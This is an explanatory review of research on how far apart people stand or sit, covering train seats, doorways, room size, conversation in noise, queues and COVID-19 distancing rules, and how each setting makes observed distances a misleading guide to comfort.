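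Keeping to one corridor also had a drawback. Zanlungo and colleagues' model of how pairs walk includes a most comfortable distance, which they estimate from recorded positions. The estimate was 67 centimetres in the Osaka corridor, which was about three metres wide and lined with shops, and 75 centimetres in a wider corridor without shops that they had studied earlier. Both figures come from times when there were fewer than 0.05 people per square metre, so crowding can't easily explain the difference. Zanlungo and colleagues think the surroundings are probably responsible.

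## How do buildings and seating set distances?

Zanlungo and colleagues found that friends kept slightly different distances in two corridors, but in both the friends could walk wherever they liked. Passengers in a row of train seats have much less choice. Two people in neighbouring seats sit one seat's width apart whether they are married or strangers, because the carriage's designers set the distance.

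### Sitting next to strangers on a train

Evans and Wener (2007), in *Crowding and personal space invasion on the train*, studied 139 rush-hour commuters on urban trains to find out whether closeness to other passengers is stressful. They compared the density of the whole car and the density of the seats right around each passenger with three measures of stress: the passengers' own reports, the amount of cortisol (a stress hormone) in their saliva, and their performance on a task afterwards, because the effects of stress can outlast its cause.

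The density of the nearby seats affected all three measures, while the density of the whole car made no real difference. Passengers who had to sit close to others reacted badly.

The two densities can differ a lot because passengers don't spread out evenly. A passenger in a nearly full carriage may be next to the last empty seat, while one in a half-empty carriage may be sitting beside a stranger. Recording only how full each carriage is would therefore miss the density that mattered to these commuters.

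The study covered only rush-hour passengers, so its finding about whole-car density may not hold for nearly empty trains. Commuters also usually find their own seats, and someone who boards late and in a hurry is more likely to end up beside a stranger and may already be stressed.

Even so, these passengers accepted a distance that went with more stress, as measured by both their saliva and their answers. Taking a seat beside a stranger, like squeezing onto a full train, shows only that the other options, such as standing, seemed worse.

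According to Scientific American's *The Dreaded Middle Seat*, the middle seat in a bank of three is always the last to fill, and some train passengers stand by the doors for an hour rather than take it. Standing that long is tiring, so their refusal is good evidence that they dislike the middle seat. But a record of positions would be easy to misread, because a passenger standing by the doors of a busy train may be as close to other people as one sitting down.

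In a full bank of three seats, all three passengers have somebody one seat away, but only the middle passenger has somebody on both sides. A record of each person's nearest neighbour leaves out this difference.

Wener suggested armrests as a remedy because they mark out each traveller's territory and give a sense of control. Armrests would not move anyone further apart, so if he is right, the same distance can be more or less comfortable depending on what is between two people. The idea was untested, and Scientific American noted that nobody had really examined how to reduce the problem.

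### Which seat do people take when several are free?

Seat choices are more informative when several seats are open. Reidick (2020), in *Which Seat Do You Choose to Sit Down*, observed people at tables in the concourse of Leiden's central station in the Netherlands. Each table had six stools fixed to the floor, three on each side. In 71 cases, a lone person sat down at a table where one stranger already occupied a corner stool.

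| Free stool | Distance from the stranger, according to Reidick | Share of people who took it |
|---|---|---|
| Far corner, other side | 210 cm | 53.5% |
| Far corner, same side | 115 cm | 26.8% |
| Middle, other side | 115 cm | 12.7% |
| Directly opposite | 60 cm | 7.0% |
| Next to the stranger | 25 cm between the stools | 0% |

The figure of 210 centimetres looks too high. The stools are 43 centimetres wide with 25-centimetre gaps between them, so the centres of the two end stools on one side are 136 centimetres apart. The diagonal across the table is still the longest distance available, but it is probably 170 centimetres or less.

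More than half of these people took the stool furthest from the stranger, and nobody took the nearest one. These choices are much better evidence of preferred distance than seating on a full train, but they give only a lower limit on it. Someone who wanted three metres would have chosen the same stool as someone content with a metre and a half. People who did not want to share a table at all could go elsewhere, and would not appear in these figures.

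People probably considered more than distance. Reidick measured two of the free stools as equally far from the stranger, yet 19 people took the one on the stranger's side of the table, where the two would not face each other, and only nine took the one across the table. The numbers are small, but they fit Patterson and colleagues' point that a stranger sitting opposite is hard to ignore.

People may also plan for strangers who have not arrived yet. At an empty table, 83% took a corner stool, which has a neighbour on one side instead of two, compared with the 67% expected by chance. Reidick thinks people were protecting themselves against later arrivals, but a corner may also be easier to reach. Observation alone can't separate the two explanations.

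When two or more stools were occupied, more than half of the people who sat down turned round. They could not get further away, so they seem to have avoided eye contact instead. If so, position data would show this only if it included which way people were facing.

### Walking between people and between posts

A doorway also forces people close to its frame, though only for a moment. In 1987, the psychologists Warren and Whang found that people turn their shoulders when a gap is less than about 1.3 times as wide as they are, and walk straight through if it is wider. Higuchi, Seya and Imanaka (2012), in *Rule for Scaling Shoulder Rotation Angles while Walking through Apertures*, calculate that someone 40 centimetres across would start to turn at a gap of 52 centimetres, which leaves six centimetres on each side.

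People have no social reason to keep their distance from a doorframe, so those six centimetres are there to prevent a bump. For the same reason, posts are a useful control for studying how people pass each other. Suppose someone leaves more clearance when walking between two people than between two posts set the same distance apart. The walker's body width and sway are the same in both cases, so the extra clearance should be social rather than mechanical.

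*Aperture Crossing in Challenging Environments* (Hackney, 2016) compared walking between two poles with walking between two women, who wore sunglasses and kept a neutral expression. The 19 young adults in the study walked towards a goal eight metres away, through a gap 1.0 to 1.8 times their shoulder width.

The walkers turned their shoulders at gaps up to 1.3 times their shoulder width between the poles and up to 1.6 times between the women. For a walker of average build in this group, those gaps are about 59 and 73 centimetres wide. The clearance between the walker's shoulder and the obstacle averaged 10.3 centimetres with the poles and 16.2 with the women, so the social part of the clearance was about six centimetres on that side.

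Some of those six centimetres may be mechanical. In five trials, the women began to walk forward as the participant approached. Hackney included these trials to remind participants that the obstacles were human, but the trials also gave them a practical reason to be careful, since a person, unlike a pole, can step into the way. Participants approached the women at 0.83 metres per second and the poles at 1.44, which looks a lot like caution about a collision. The gaps also differed in shape, because the space between two people is narrowest at the shoulders and wider at the head.

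Tomono, Makino and colleagues (2019), in *How Does a Walker Pass Between Two People Standing in Different Configurations*, dealt with both problems by building two frames from plastic pipe, each 45 centimetres wide and a little over two metres tall. Ten men walked between the frames, which were either empty or each had a man standing still inside. The gap therefore had the same edges whether or not the frames were occupied. It was between 50 and 80 centimetres wide, and the men in the frames faced in various directions.

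Averaged over all the widths, the walkers turned their shoulders by 14.7 degrees between empty frames, 18.6 degrees when the two men faced each other across the gap, and 18.3 degrees when the men faced the oncoming walker, as the women in Hackney's experiment had. Only the arrangement with the men facing each other differed reliably from the empty frames, and only just. With only ten walkers, we can't conclude much from that arrangement passing the statistical test and the other narrowly failing it.

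The walkers' speed barely changed, whoever was in the frames. This suggests that walkers in Hackney's experiment slowed more because people might move than because of personal space. But the walkers still left extra room for people in the frames. The widest gap at which they turned was 55 centimetres with empty frames and 65 when the men inside faced the walker or each other. That is an extra five centimetres on each side, close to Hackney's result, though the measurement is coarse because Tomono and colleagues changed the gap in steps of five centimetres.

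Older adults turn their shoulders when a gap is narrower than about 1.6 times their shoulder width, even if the gap is between two posts. Hackney's young adults used the same ratio between people. In another of Hackney's experiments, young adults on a narrow, raised walkway started turning at 1.5 instead of 1.3. An older man who leaves two strangers extra room in a doorway may therefore be doing so because he is unsteady rather than courteous, and may leave two posts the same room.

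It is also unclear whether walkers judge the space they need as a ratio of their width or as a fixed margin in centimetres. Higuchi and colleagues had eight people carry horizontal bars up to 2.5 times as wide as their bodies, and the amount they turned fitted a roughly constant margin better than a constant ratio. In Hackney's own test with wide trays, people kept to 1.3 times the width of the tray. For most people walking with empty hands, the two rules give nearly the same result.

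None of these clearances is a comfort distance. Hackney told participants to go between the women on every trial, so they could not walk around them. They passed about 16 centimetres from a stranger's shoulder because the task required it. When people have more room, they can add social distance by taking a detour. Hackney describes a 1976 field study by Knowles and colleagues of how people walked past an occupied bench and an empty one. People kept further from the bench when somebody was sitting on it, and further still from a group. The empty bench served as a comparison without people, as the poles did, but the walkers could choose how far away to stay.

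### Room size and ceiling height

Walls can affect spacing even when there is plenty of space. In one of four experiments on the setting of a conversation in *The influence of contextual variables on interpersonal spacing* (Worchel, 1986), men chose how far to be from a stranger in rectangular and square rooms with floor areas of about 8 or 18 square metres. They kept a greater distance in the small rectangular room than in the large one, but size made no difference in the square rooms.

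This is the opposite of what a shortage of space would produce. Even in a square room of 8 square metres, two people can stand well over two metres apart, so the walls did not force anyone to be close. Worchel explained the results with Argyle and Dean's 1965 equilibrium model, in which people try to keep intimacy at a level that suits them, partly by adjusting their distance. If a small room makes a conversation feel more intimate, stepping back restores the balance. The model doesn't obviously explain why the room's shape should matter.

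Han, DeVeaux and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of spatial dimensions of virtual environments on attitudes*, found evidence to the contrary. In their study, 110 students met in virtual reality once a week for four weeks, in groups of three or four, for discussions of about 20 minutes. The students wore headsets at home and moved their avatars with a joystick. The virtual rooms had either a low ceiling, averaging 2.4 metres, or a high one, averaging 19.5 metres. The floor area was either about 86 square metres or, on average, about 3,800 square metres.

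Neither a high ceiling nor a large floor alone had a detectable effect on how far apart the avatars stood. Together, they added about 35 centimetres, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 57. Every room had far more floor than the groups needed, so a lack of space can't explain the difference.

The two experiments may not contradict each other, because Han's small rooms had nearly five times the floor area of Worchel's large ones. People might both step back in a cramped office and spread out in a stadium. The experiments differ in almost every other respect too. Worchel's men met one stranger in person, while Han's students met the same group every week and could not bump into anyone. Han and colleagues made no prediction about distance before they collected the data, so their result needs replication before designers rely on it.

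An older Japanese result agrees with Han's. In *空間の大きさが対人距離に及ぼす効果について* (on how the size of a space affects interpersonal distance), Konishi describes a 1979 study by Nagase and colleagues in which personal space grew with the size of the room, but says it had few data and inadequate statistics. Konishi also points out that when the stop-distance method is used to compare rooms, the approach must start from the same distance in each one. Otherwise, an assistant in a large room may start from further away, and the experimenter can't tell whether the room or the longer approach changed the stopping distance.

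Other researchers have fixed the distance and measured how people react to it. BPS Research Digest's *How room and desk size affect people's comfort discussing personal issues* (2013) describes an experiment by Vanessa Okken and colleagues in which 86 people talked to a student in a room of 16 or about 20 square metres, across a desk that kept them 80 or 160 centimetres apart. People felt more comfortable talking about private matters in the larger room at the larger desk. A larger desk is also a larger barrier, so the extra distance may not fully explain the result.

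*Environmental determinants of self-disclosure*, a thesis that tested three distances in two sizes of room, found no effect of room size on how people behaved in an interview. People were less friendly, both in their manner and in what they said, when they had to sit closer to the interviewer. In both studies, imposed closeness made a personal conversation harder, but the findings differ on whether the room matters.

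If Worchel and Han are both right, a building limits where people can stand and may also change how much distance they want. People in a small room may want more distance even though the room allows less. Somebody who treats walls only as limits would then underestimate how uncomfortable people are in a small, full room. The evidence that buildings change how much distance people want is much weaker than the evidence that fixed seats keep people at distances they dislike.

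In Han's experiment, distance changed more over the weeks than it did with the architecture. The avatars stood about 14 centimetres further apart each week, or about 40 centimetres further apart in the last session than in the first. The students might have grown used to the software, but they also had a different activity every week. In the first session they listed pros and cons on sticky notes, and in the third they built a meditation room together.

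## How do tasks change the distance people keep?

Han's experiment can't show whether the students spread out because their activities changed, since the activity and the week always changed together. To find out how a task affects distance, researchers have to change the task while keeping the room and the people the same. Studies of conversation in noise come close to this. Two people talk in a room with plenty of space, the researchers turn up the noise, and the pair can speak up, move closer or do both.

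The review *The Interrelation Between Peripersonal Action Space and Interpersonal Social Space* describes interpersonal distance as a balance between the need to interact efficiently and the motives that draw people together or push them apart. Noise increases the need for efficiency, but there is no obvious reason why it should make people like being close to each other more.

### Friends at a loud party

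The most detailed evidence comes from one experiment at Macquarie University in Sydney. *Conversational distance adaptation in noise and its effect on signal-to-noise ratio* (Weisser, Miles et al., 2021) reported the distances and sound levels. *Behavioral dynamics of conversation, (mis)communication and coordination in noisy environments* (Miles, Weisser et al., 2023) used the same data to follow how pairs of participants adjusted over time, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

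The experiment had 22 pairs of young adults, made up of 14 pairs of friends, six couples and two pairs of siblings. They wore open headphones, which played recordings of real places but let a partner's voice through. The quietest recording was of a library at 53 decibels, and the loudest was of a party with music at 92. (A rise of 10 decibels means ten times the sound power.) Each conversation lasted two minutes, and motion sensors tracked both heads. In the standing version, the pair began 2.5 metres apart and could move freely, as needed for a comfortable conversation. In the seated version, they faced each other across a small round table and could lean but not get up.

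For every extra decibel of noise, standing pairs moved 2.0 centimetres closer and seated pairs 0.70. From the noise level of the library to that of the party, the total was about 78 centimetres for standing pairs and 27 for seated pairs. The pairs did most of this in the first five to ten seconds and then roughly kept their distance. When somebody signalled a misunderstanding, such as by saying "what?" or "huh?", the pair moved another five centimetres closer on average, and the talker spoke 3.2 decibels louder.

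Moving closer helps because a voice arrives about 6 decibels louder each time the distance halves:

- Gain in decibels ≈ 20 × log₁₀(old distance ÷ new distance)

At the loud party, standing pairs gained up to 9.0 decibels by moving closer together, which means they cut the distance between them to a little over a third of what it was at the start. Seated pairs gained at most 2.2 decibels, by cutting the distance by about a fifth.

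The pairs also raised their voices, by 0.32 decibels for each decibel of noise, whether they were standing or sitting. Even together, the two adjustments fell well short of offsetting the noise. Understanding speech depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is how much louder the voice is than the noise at the listener's ear. From the library to the party, this ratio fell by about 16 decibels for standing pairs and 21 for seated ones. In the three loudest scenes, the pairs had about 1.2 misunderstandings a minute, compared with 0.3 in the quieter ones.

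No pair could have made up for 39 decibels by moving closer alone, because they would have had to shrink the gap to about a ninetieth, from one metre to just over one centimetre. Still, people at the party could have come closer than they did, and each further halving of the distance would have gained them another 6 decibels. They may have had practical reasons to stop, so the point where they stopped isn't necessarily the point where closeness became unpleasant. Hadley, Brimijoin and Whitmer (2019), in *Speech, movement, and gaze behaviours during dyadic conversation in noise*, found that people look more at each other's mouths as noise rises, which is hard to do when someone is talking into your ear.

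The extra closeness also had no detectable effect on misunderstandings in the loudest scenes, where standing and seated pairs had about the same number. Miles and colleagues may have missed an effect because they could only count misunderstandings that somebody pointed out, and listeners often let them pass.

### Strangers in fixed chairs

Hadley and colleagues ran an experiment in Glasgow with 15 pairs of strangers, whose average age was 61. Each pair sat face to face inside a ring of loudspeakers, in chairs 1.5 metres apart that the researchers asked them not to move. The noise varied between 54 and 78 decibels. With each 6-decibel increase, the partners' heads came one centimetre closer together.

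| Pairs | Position | Range of noise | Closer over the whole range | Closer per decibel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends, couples and siblings (Miles and colleagues) | Standing, free to walk | 53–92 dB | about 78 cm | 2.0 cm |
| The same pairs | Seated at a table | 53–92 dB | about 27 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Strangers (Hadley and colleagues) | Seated in fixed chairs | 54–78 dB | about 4 cm | 0.17 cm |

By moving four centimetres closer, the strangers gained about a quarter of a decibel, while the noise rose by 24 decibels. Hadley and colleagues suggest that people came no closer because invading someone's space is socially inappropriate. If so, the difference between the Sydney friends and the Glasgow strangers would partly reflect how much strangers mind being close.

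However, the two groups differed in too many other ways. The Glasgow chairs stayed where they were, as Hadley and colleagues acknowledge. Leaning in also raises the sound level less when people start further apart. Coming 10 centimetres closer gains 0.6 decibels from 1.5 metres and 1.9 decibels from 50 centimetres. The strangers may have found that leaning wasn't worth the effort.

The timing of the noise could also matter. In Glasgow, the noise changed every 15 to 25 seconds while people kept talking. *Conversation in small groups* (Hadley, Whitmer and colleagues, 2020) suggests that people in such an experiment may hardly move back when it goes quiet, because the noise could soon return. That would make the difference in distance between loud and quiet conditions look smaller than it is. The Sydney pairs returned to their starting positions before every conversation, so they chose their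 distance again each time.

A better test would let strangers stand and walk about as the friends did. The closest study is a pilot by Hladek and Seeber, *Effects of noise presence and noise position on interpersonal distance*, in which two groups of three people stood in a simulated underground station. They stood 10 to 20 centimetres closer in noise of 70 decibels than in quiet, which gained them about one decibel. But only six people took part, including the first author, and the paper doesn't report how well they knew each other. Slomianka, May and Dau (2025), in *Impact of Background Noise on Turn-Taking Dynamics in Triadic Conversations*, also found shorter distances in noise among ten groups of three. Noise does seem to bring people closer together, though the size of the effect varies enormously.

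People might also have been trying to get away from the noise rather than closer to each other. In the 2020 experiment, groups of three sat 3.8 centimetres closer when the loudspeakers played a babble of voices than when they played steady noise at the same levels. Hadley and colleagues put the acoustic gain at 0.11 decibels and the halving rule gives about 0.2, both negligible. They suggest people may have been moving away from the voices all around them. This can't explain the Sydney result, because the noise there came through headphones and was equally loud wherever people stood.

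### What would an observer conclude?

In the Sydney room, the same two friends walked up to each other and stood close together to talk at a simulated party, then stood much further apart in a simulated library. Because the noise played through headphones, an observer in the room would have heard little of it and could easily have guessed that the friends were getting on better in the first conversation.

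Researchers who work from video can easily end up in this position. The paper introducing *FIDAC* (2026), a program that extracts interpersonal distance from video, starts from the idea that distance reveals a good deal about how people perceive others. It often does, but someone could use such a program to measure every distance in the Sydney experiment perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion, because the reason for the distances was in the sound.

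Posture is ambiguous in the same way. Hládek and Seeber (2025), in *Head, posture, and full-body gestures in unscripted dyadic conversations in noise*, labelled the movements of eight people talking in pairs. Their scheme lists interest, affiliation and trying to hear better as possible reasons for leaning forward. They report that leaning changed with noise, but the result was no longer statistically significant after a standard correction and, with eight people, could easily be chance.

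The standing pairs could go wherever they liked, and the researchers had told them to make themselves comfortable, so the distance they chose was their comfort distance, but only for talking at a very loud party. The observer's error is to expect the same distance from them in a library. An observer who knows the noise level can avoid this error, while one who doesn't will get an average over whatever places happened to be in the recordings.

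### Other tasks that reward closeness

Noise gives people a reason to stand closer, but they can still stay back and miss half the conversation, and some presumably do. If they move closer, hearing was worth any discomfort they felt at that distance. This limits how uncomfortable they could have been, but only loosely, since we rarely know how much the conversation mattered to them.

Queueing also gives people a reason to stand close together, because someone who leaves a wide gap may find another person standing in it or have to keep explaining that they are in the queue. Nakauchi and Simmons (2000), in *A Social Robot that Stands in Line*, built a robot that could join a line of people and buy a cup of coffee. To model the line, they measured what they call the personal space of people who are queueing. This measurement suits a robot that has to find the end of a queue and stand there,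 but it is less useful for deciding how close the robot should come to somebody in a corridor, where people have no place in line to protect.

In a queue, only the person behind chooses the gap, because the person in front can't move away without crowding somebody else. If a customer stands 40 centimetres behind a stranger, we may learn something about the customer but very little about the stranger.

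People waiting for a train also have a reason to bunch up. In *Waiting in crowded places*, an experiment with up to 100 participants on a mock railway platform, knowing that a train was coming led people to gather at one side rather than spread over the whole platform, though the distances within the crowd could still be fairly even. Dividing the number of people by the platform's area would therefore make it look as if they had more room than they used and stood close together by choice. In a sense they did, but probably because they wanted a good place to board.

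These people were waiting, so the experiment gives little evidence of how they behave when they are late and the doors are closing. The walkers in Navarra mostly came closer together when they hurried, even though they had been reminded to keep their distance, and passengers running for a train have no such reminders. I expect these passengers to accept much shorter distances for a few seconds, and those distances would be poor evidence of what they find comfortable.

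### Tasks that leave no choice

Some tasks fix the distance between people almost completely, as carrying a table does. If the same two people then carry a small, heavy box up the stairs, their faces may be half a metre apart, but this doesn't show that they have become friends. The table in the Sydney experiment had a similar but milder effect. The noise gave seated pairs a reason to move closer, but the table limited how close they could get.

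Care work often requires people to be closer than would be acceptable in most other settings. A dentist works well inside Hall's intimate zone, usually on a near stranger. Any other dentist would come just as close, so the patient's only alternative is to go without treatment. Keeping the appointment, like squeezing onto a full train, shows only that the alternative seemed worse.

One way to tell whether a task rewards closeness or requires it is to ask whether people would change their distance if the reward changed. When the Sydney noise dropped, people kept more distance. A dentist and patient will be just as close during drilling, however much the dentist is paid or the patient cares about the tooth. Recording more dental appointments would not show how comfortable they are, because the distance hardly varies.

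Most of these encounters still include moments when the task doesn't determine how close people stand. A nurse has to be within arm's reach to put a blood pressure cuff on a patient, but can explain the reading from anywhere in the room. A customer has to reach the card machine to pay, but can stand farther away when asking where the milk is. Distances in those moments are better evidence of comfort than distances during the task, as long as the observer allows for people sometimes being slow to step back, like Hirschauer's riders in a half-empty lift.

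## What do enforced distancing rules do to spacing and to comfort?

In spring 2020, governments told people to stay a set distance from anyone outside their household to slow the spread of COVID-19. The distance was one metre in France, 1.5 metres in the Netherlands and Germany, six feet (1.8 metres) in the United States and two metres in the United Kingdom. These rules pushed people further apart, often in places where cameras were already recording, whereas full trains and loud parties bring people closer together.

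Most of these distances are well above the metre or so people choose for talking to a stranger. Welsch, Hecht and colleagues (2020), in *Interpersonal Distance in the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, warned that so much distance could itself cause discomfort. The formula from Welsch's earlier experiment suggests that someone who likes to talk at one metre would feel about 23 points of discomfort at 1.5 metres, as much as if the other person stood 17 centimetres too close.

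### Passengers on a station platform

Some of the best field measurements come from platform 3 at Utrecht Central, the busiest railway station in the Netherlands. Overhead sensors had recorded passengers' positions there since 2017, accurate to within 5 to 10 centimetres. *Monitoring physical distancing for crowd management* (Pouw, Toschi and colleagues, 2020) uses these recordings to compare spacing before and during the 1.5-metre rule.

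The platform was also much less busy in 2020, so passengers would have stood further apart even without a rule. The sensors normally recorded about 100,000 paths a day, but only about 16,000 in the two months after the outbreak. Pouw and colleagues allowed for this by comparing moments when the platform held the same number of people.

With the same number of people on the platform, passengers stood close together less often under the distancing rule. In a snapshot from May 2019, about a third of 75 passengers stood within 1.5 metres of someone else. In one from May 2020, only three of 75 broke the rule. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the second figure leaves out people who were travelling together. But 75 people on about 450 square metres can each keep roughly 2.6 metres from their nearest neighbour, so lack of room can't explain the difference.

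The distancing rule's effect on spacing weakened within weeks. Between late April and late June 2020, the average time a passenger spent between 1 and 1.5 metres from strangers rose 3.5-fold, after adjusting for more frequent trains, and grew faster than the number of passengers. Time spent within half a metre of a stranger stayed at a fraction of a second. People may have been returning to their usual distances from strangers, which are seldom as short as half a metre. Pouw and colleagues could not tell whether passengers cared less about the rule or found it harder to follow as the station filled up.

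Density clearly made distancing harder. On one day in June, about 11% of passengers spent more than 30 seconds within 1.5 metres of strangers. This share hardly changed until the platform held 0.2 people per square metre, then rose sharply at higher densities. The walkers in Navarra had trouble keeping even one metre apart at similar densities.

The building also affected spacing. One passenger came within 1.5 metres of 28 other people, largely by waiting next to the escalator. Pouw and colleagues took this as a sign that nobody should wait there, rather than that the passenger was willing to break the distancing rule.

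Their software classified two people as companions if they spent more than 90% of their time within 1.5 metres of each other and more than 40% within one metre. This is a sensible shortcut for counting distancing violations, but it would work poorly for studying comfort because it would classify two strangers who shared a bench for the whole wait as companions.

### Street cameras in Amsterdam

For *Social distancing compliance* (2021), Hoeben, Bernasco and colleagues watched five-minute clips of three busy places in central Amsterdam, recorded on 18 afternoons between late February and early May 2020. They counted how often people came within 1.5 metres of each other, leaving out people who touched, for example by holding hands, because they probably lived together.

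The count fell between 7 and 21 March. The government first mentioned 1.5 metres on 15 March and announced fines on 23 March, so people had moved apart before they could be fined for standing close. The count rose again from early April, although the rule and the fines were still in place.

Part of this pattern reflects how many people were out, because an empty street offers few chances to come close to anyone. After Hoeben and colleagues removed the overall trend, the number of people on the street accounted for about two thirds of the day-to-day variation in violations. But on days when Amsterdam's residents spent more time away from home, violations were more frequent than expected from the number of people in view.

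A much larger study, *Association Between Social Distancing Compliance and Public Place Crowding* (Liebst, Bernasco and colleagues, 2025), found lower compliance. It used software to measure distances in 56,429 still pictures from 49 Amsterdam cameras. Of the 539,127 people in them, 44% were within 1.5 metres of somebody else. The chance of being that close rose by about 9 percentage points for every ten extra people in view.

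These streets had plenty of room. A typical picture showed seven people on about 650 square metres. Even if 20 people stood at random spots in that area, only about 20% would have somebody within 1.5 metres. Liebst and colleagues suggest that pedestrians gravitate towards each other, perhaps because they keep to the middle of the street. They also point out that many were probably walking with household members, whom the rule exempted and the software could not identify. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the gap, so the 44% is weak evidence of how close people were willing to come to strangers.

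In shops and queues, floor stickers often set the distance more directly. Customers who stand on them are as far apart as the stickers, much as train passengers in a row are as far apart as their seats. The spacing in such a queue therefore mostly reflects where the stickers were placed.

### The same people before and during the pandemic

Camera footage of where people stood cannot show whether they had come to want more room. In *Personal space increases during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Holt, Zapetis and colleagues (2022) had run stop-distance tests with 19 people in Boston shortly before the first lockdown. Twelve of them repeated the tests between July and December 2020. They faced both real assistants and avatars, which are simulated people seen through a virtual reality headset.

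| Test | Before | During | Increase | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real person approaches | 78.8 cm | 124.5 cm | 58% | 1.66 |
| Participant approaches real person | 62.0 cm | 99.0 cm | 60% | 1.12 |
| Avatar approaches | 93.1 cm | 125.1 cm | 34% | 0.84 |
| Participant approaches avatar | 72.6 cm | 96.9 cm | 33% | 0.89 |

The effect size is the average increase divided by the standard deviation of the individual increases. A value of 1.66 means the average increase was large compared with how much the increase varied between people. All four effect sizes are large by the usual standards in psychology. However, 12 people is a small group, and those most afraid of infection may have been the least willing to return.

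A separate comparison of 249 students supports the result. Those tested after March 2020 kept more distance than those tested in the two months before the pandemic or in earlier years. The two earlier groups did not differ, so a slow trend that began before the pandemic is unlikely to explain the increase.

The instructions leave some doubt about whether the increase in distance reflects comfort, because in late 2020 people asked about their normal distance from a stranger might honestly have described the rule instead. A researcher on the project told Scientific American that people follow a distancing rule deliberately but keep their normal distance mostly without thinking. The participants' distances were well under six feet, so they were not just repeating the rule. They also agreed more strongly with the statement "I want to move away" when somebody stood close, which is more direct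 evidence that closeness had become less comfortable.

### Was it the rule, the fear or the habit?

The distancing rule, the fear of infection and the habit of standing apart all began within a few weeks of each other. To separate their effects, researchers need a comparison in which one changes and the others stay roughly the same.

Nobody can catch a virus from an avatar, yet personal space also grew towards avatars, by about two thirds as much as towards real people. The real assistants took off their masks for the test, so some of the difference may have been a reaction to the risk of infection in the room. Holt and colleagues think the response to avatars had become partly automatic, but such a habit could have started from either fear or a rule. In their study, personal space grew most in people who thought they were likely to be infected, and its growth was unrelated to actual case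 rates in their towns. Iachini, Frassinetti and colleagues (2021), in *Social Distance during the COVID-19 Pandemic Reflects Perceived Rather Than Actual Risk*, found a similar link in Italy.

Another approach is to change how risky the other person seems. Fini, Tummolini and Borghi (2021), in *Contextual modulation of preferred social distance during the Covid-19 pandemic*, showed 60 Italians the same male figure with five different descriptions in the summer of 2020. The participants indicated how close they would go to him, or let him come, on a scale from 60 centimetres to 8 metres:

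- A stranger: 4.64 metres
- A friend just off an international flight: 3.62 metres
- A friend who works in a hospital: 3.36 metres
- A friend back from a bike ride: 2.40 metres
- Somebody who shares the participant's home: 1.72 metres

The scale probably inflated these figures, since few people can have wanted to stay 1.72 metres from someone they lived with. The differences between the figures are more useful. Participants wanted about a metre more from the two friends who were more likely to be infected than from the third. The extra distance looks like fear of infection, since all three were friends and the distancing advice made no distinction between them.

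In Croatia, the increase also depended on the relationship. Hromatko and colleagues found that preferred distance on the graphic scale grew between 2016 and 2020 by 33 centimetres for strangers, 23 for acquaintances and only 7 for close persons. People who were more anxious about COVID-19 or more averse to germs preferred more distance from all three groups.

Masks changed the apparent risk as well. Early in the pandemic, people in Italy kept further from masked people than from unmasked people, according to *During the COVID-19 pandemic participants prefer settings with a face mask* (2022), probably because a mask suggested that the wearer was ill. By 2022 masks had the opposite effect in Taiwan, where young people let a masked stranger come about 50 centimetres closer than an unmasked one (Chen, Lee and colleagues, *Perceived interpersonal distance changes in young Taiwanese pre and post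 SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, 2024).

In Germany, case numbers fell while the distancing rule stayed in force. Welsch, Wessels and colleagues (2021), in *Physical distancing and the perception of interpersonal distance in the COVID-19 crisis*, questioned 136 people repeatedly from late March 2020. On average, they remembered preferring 118 centimetres before the pandemic, preferred 183 during it and expected to prefer 141 afterwards. In August, when infections were few, the current preference dropped by about 17 centimetres, and it recovered in the autumn as cases rose.

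The drop was about a quarter of the original 65-centimetre increase, so most of the increase persisted through a summer of low risk. The rule could explain the remaining increase, since respondents thought 172 centimetres was the proper distance and may partly have been reporting what they thought they should prefer. But only about half of them answered in August, and some fear surely remained.

An Israeli study, *Perception of interpersonal distance and social distancing before and during COVID-19 pandemic* (Givon-Benjio, Sokolover and colleagues, 2024), found no clear increase in distance. The researchers told people they were about to be interviewed, asked them to fetch a chair and sit down, and measured how far the chair was from the interviewer's. The distance averaged 217.6 centimetres before the pandemic and 222.0 between late 2020 and mid-2022, in two separate groups of just under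 90 people. These figures are compatible with a real increase of up to about 15 centimetres, but not with one of 30.

The participants did not know their distance was being measured, so they had less reason than survey respondents to appear compliant. But they already sat more than two metres away before the pandemic, so a two-metre guideline could change very little. The result doesn't show that people who normally stand a metre apart were equally unaffected. In a later Israeli group, people who were more anxious about COVID-19 preferred more distance, which again suggests that fear played a role.

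### Did the old distances come back?

People still preferred larger distances more than a year into the pandemic. Croy, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *COVID-19 and social distancing*, compared two international surveys with nearly 14,000 responses in total. In May and June 2021, when infections were falling, preferred distances were 54% greater than two years before the pandemic. Yet people also reported touching each other more often than before, so their stated preferences did not fully match their reported behavior.

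In Taiwan, Chen and colleagues tested 100 young people near the peak of infections in May and June 2022, and 100 in April and May 2023, just after the government stopped requiring masks. Participants moved a figure towards a stranger on a screen until they were about to feel uncomfortable. The average distance fell from 170.3 centimetres in 2022 to 81.0 in 2023. Masks still affected the distance, but by only about 20 centimetres.

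Chen and colleagues had no measurements from before the pandemic, so they can't say whether 81 centimetres was a return to normal. They suggest it may have been shorter than normal, because an earlier survey put the distance from strangers in the region at about 110 centimetres. But that survey asked what distance was comfortable for a conversation, while Chen's participants stopped only when they were about to feel uncomfortable, which usually gives a shorter distance.

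The risk, the rules and people's habits all changed during that year, so the fall in distance doesn't show which of them had kept people further apart. *Social distancing between personal belongings during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) cites evidence that fear also faded in Japan, where by 2023 people felt no more vulnerable to infection than they had before the pandemic.

None of these studies tested the same people before, during and after the pandemic. The Germans who expected to want an extra 23 centimetres afterwards may have been right about themselves, but the Taiwanese results suggest that a large, lasting change is unlikely.

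### Reading a distance kept under a rule

A distancing rule prevents people from standing close together, or at least penalises them for it. In the Netherlands the fine was 390 euros. Someone who stands exactly 1.5 metres from a stranger to obey the rule might be comfortable at 80 centimetres. Observed spacing therefore tends to overstate comfort distance under a rule and understate it in a crowd. On a busy platform in 2020 both errors occurred at once, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

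Distances well beyond the required one are more informative, because the rule doesn't explain them. Someone who keeps three metres away when the rule requires only 1.5 is probably afraid, wants the room or has some other reason to stand there.

A rule that lasts for months may also change the distance people prefer, as the Boston results suggest. In that case, correcting for the rule would not recover people's pre-pandemic comfort distance, and a comfort distance measured during the pandemic could soon be out of date. A robot that kept the distance young Taiwanese people wanted in 2022 would have stayed almost 90 centimetres further away than they needed a year later.

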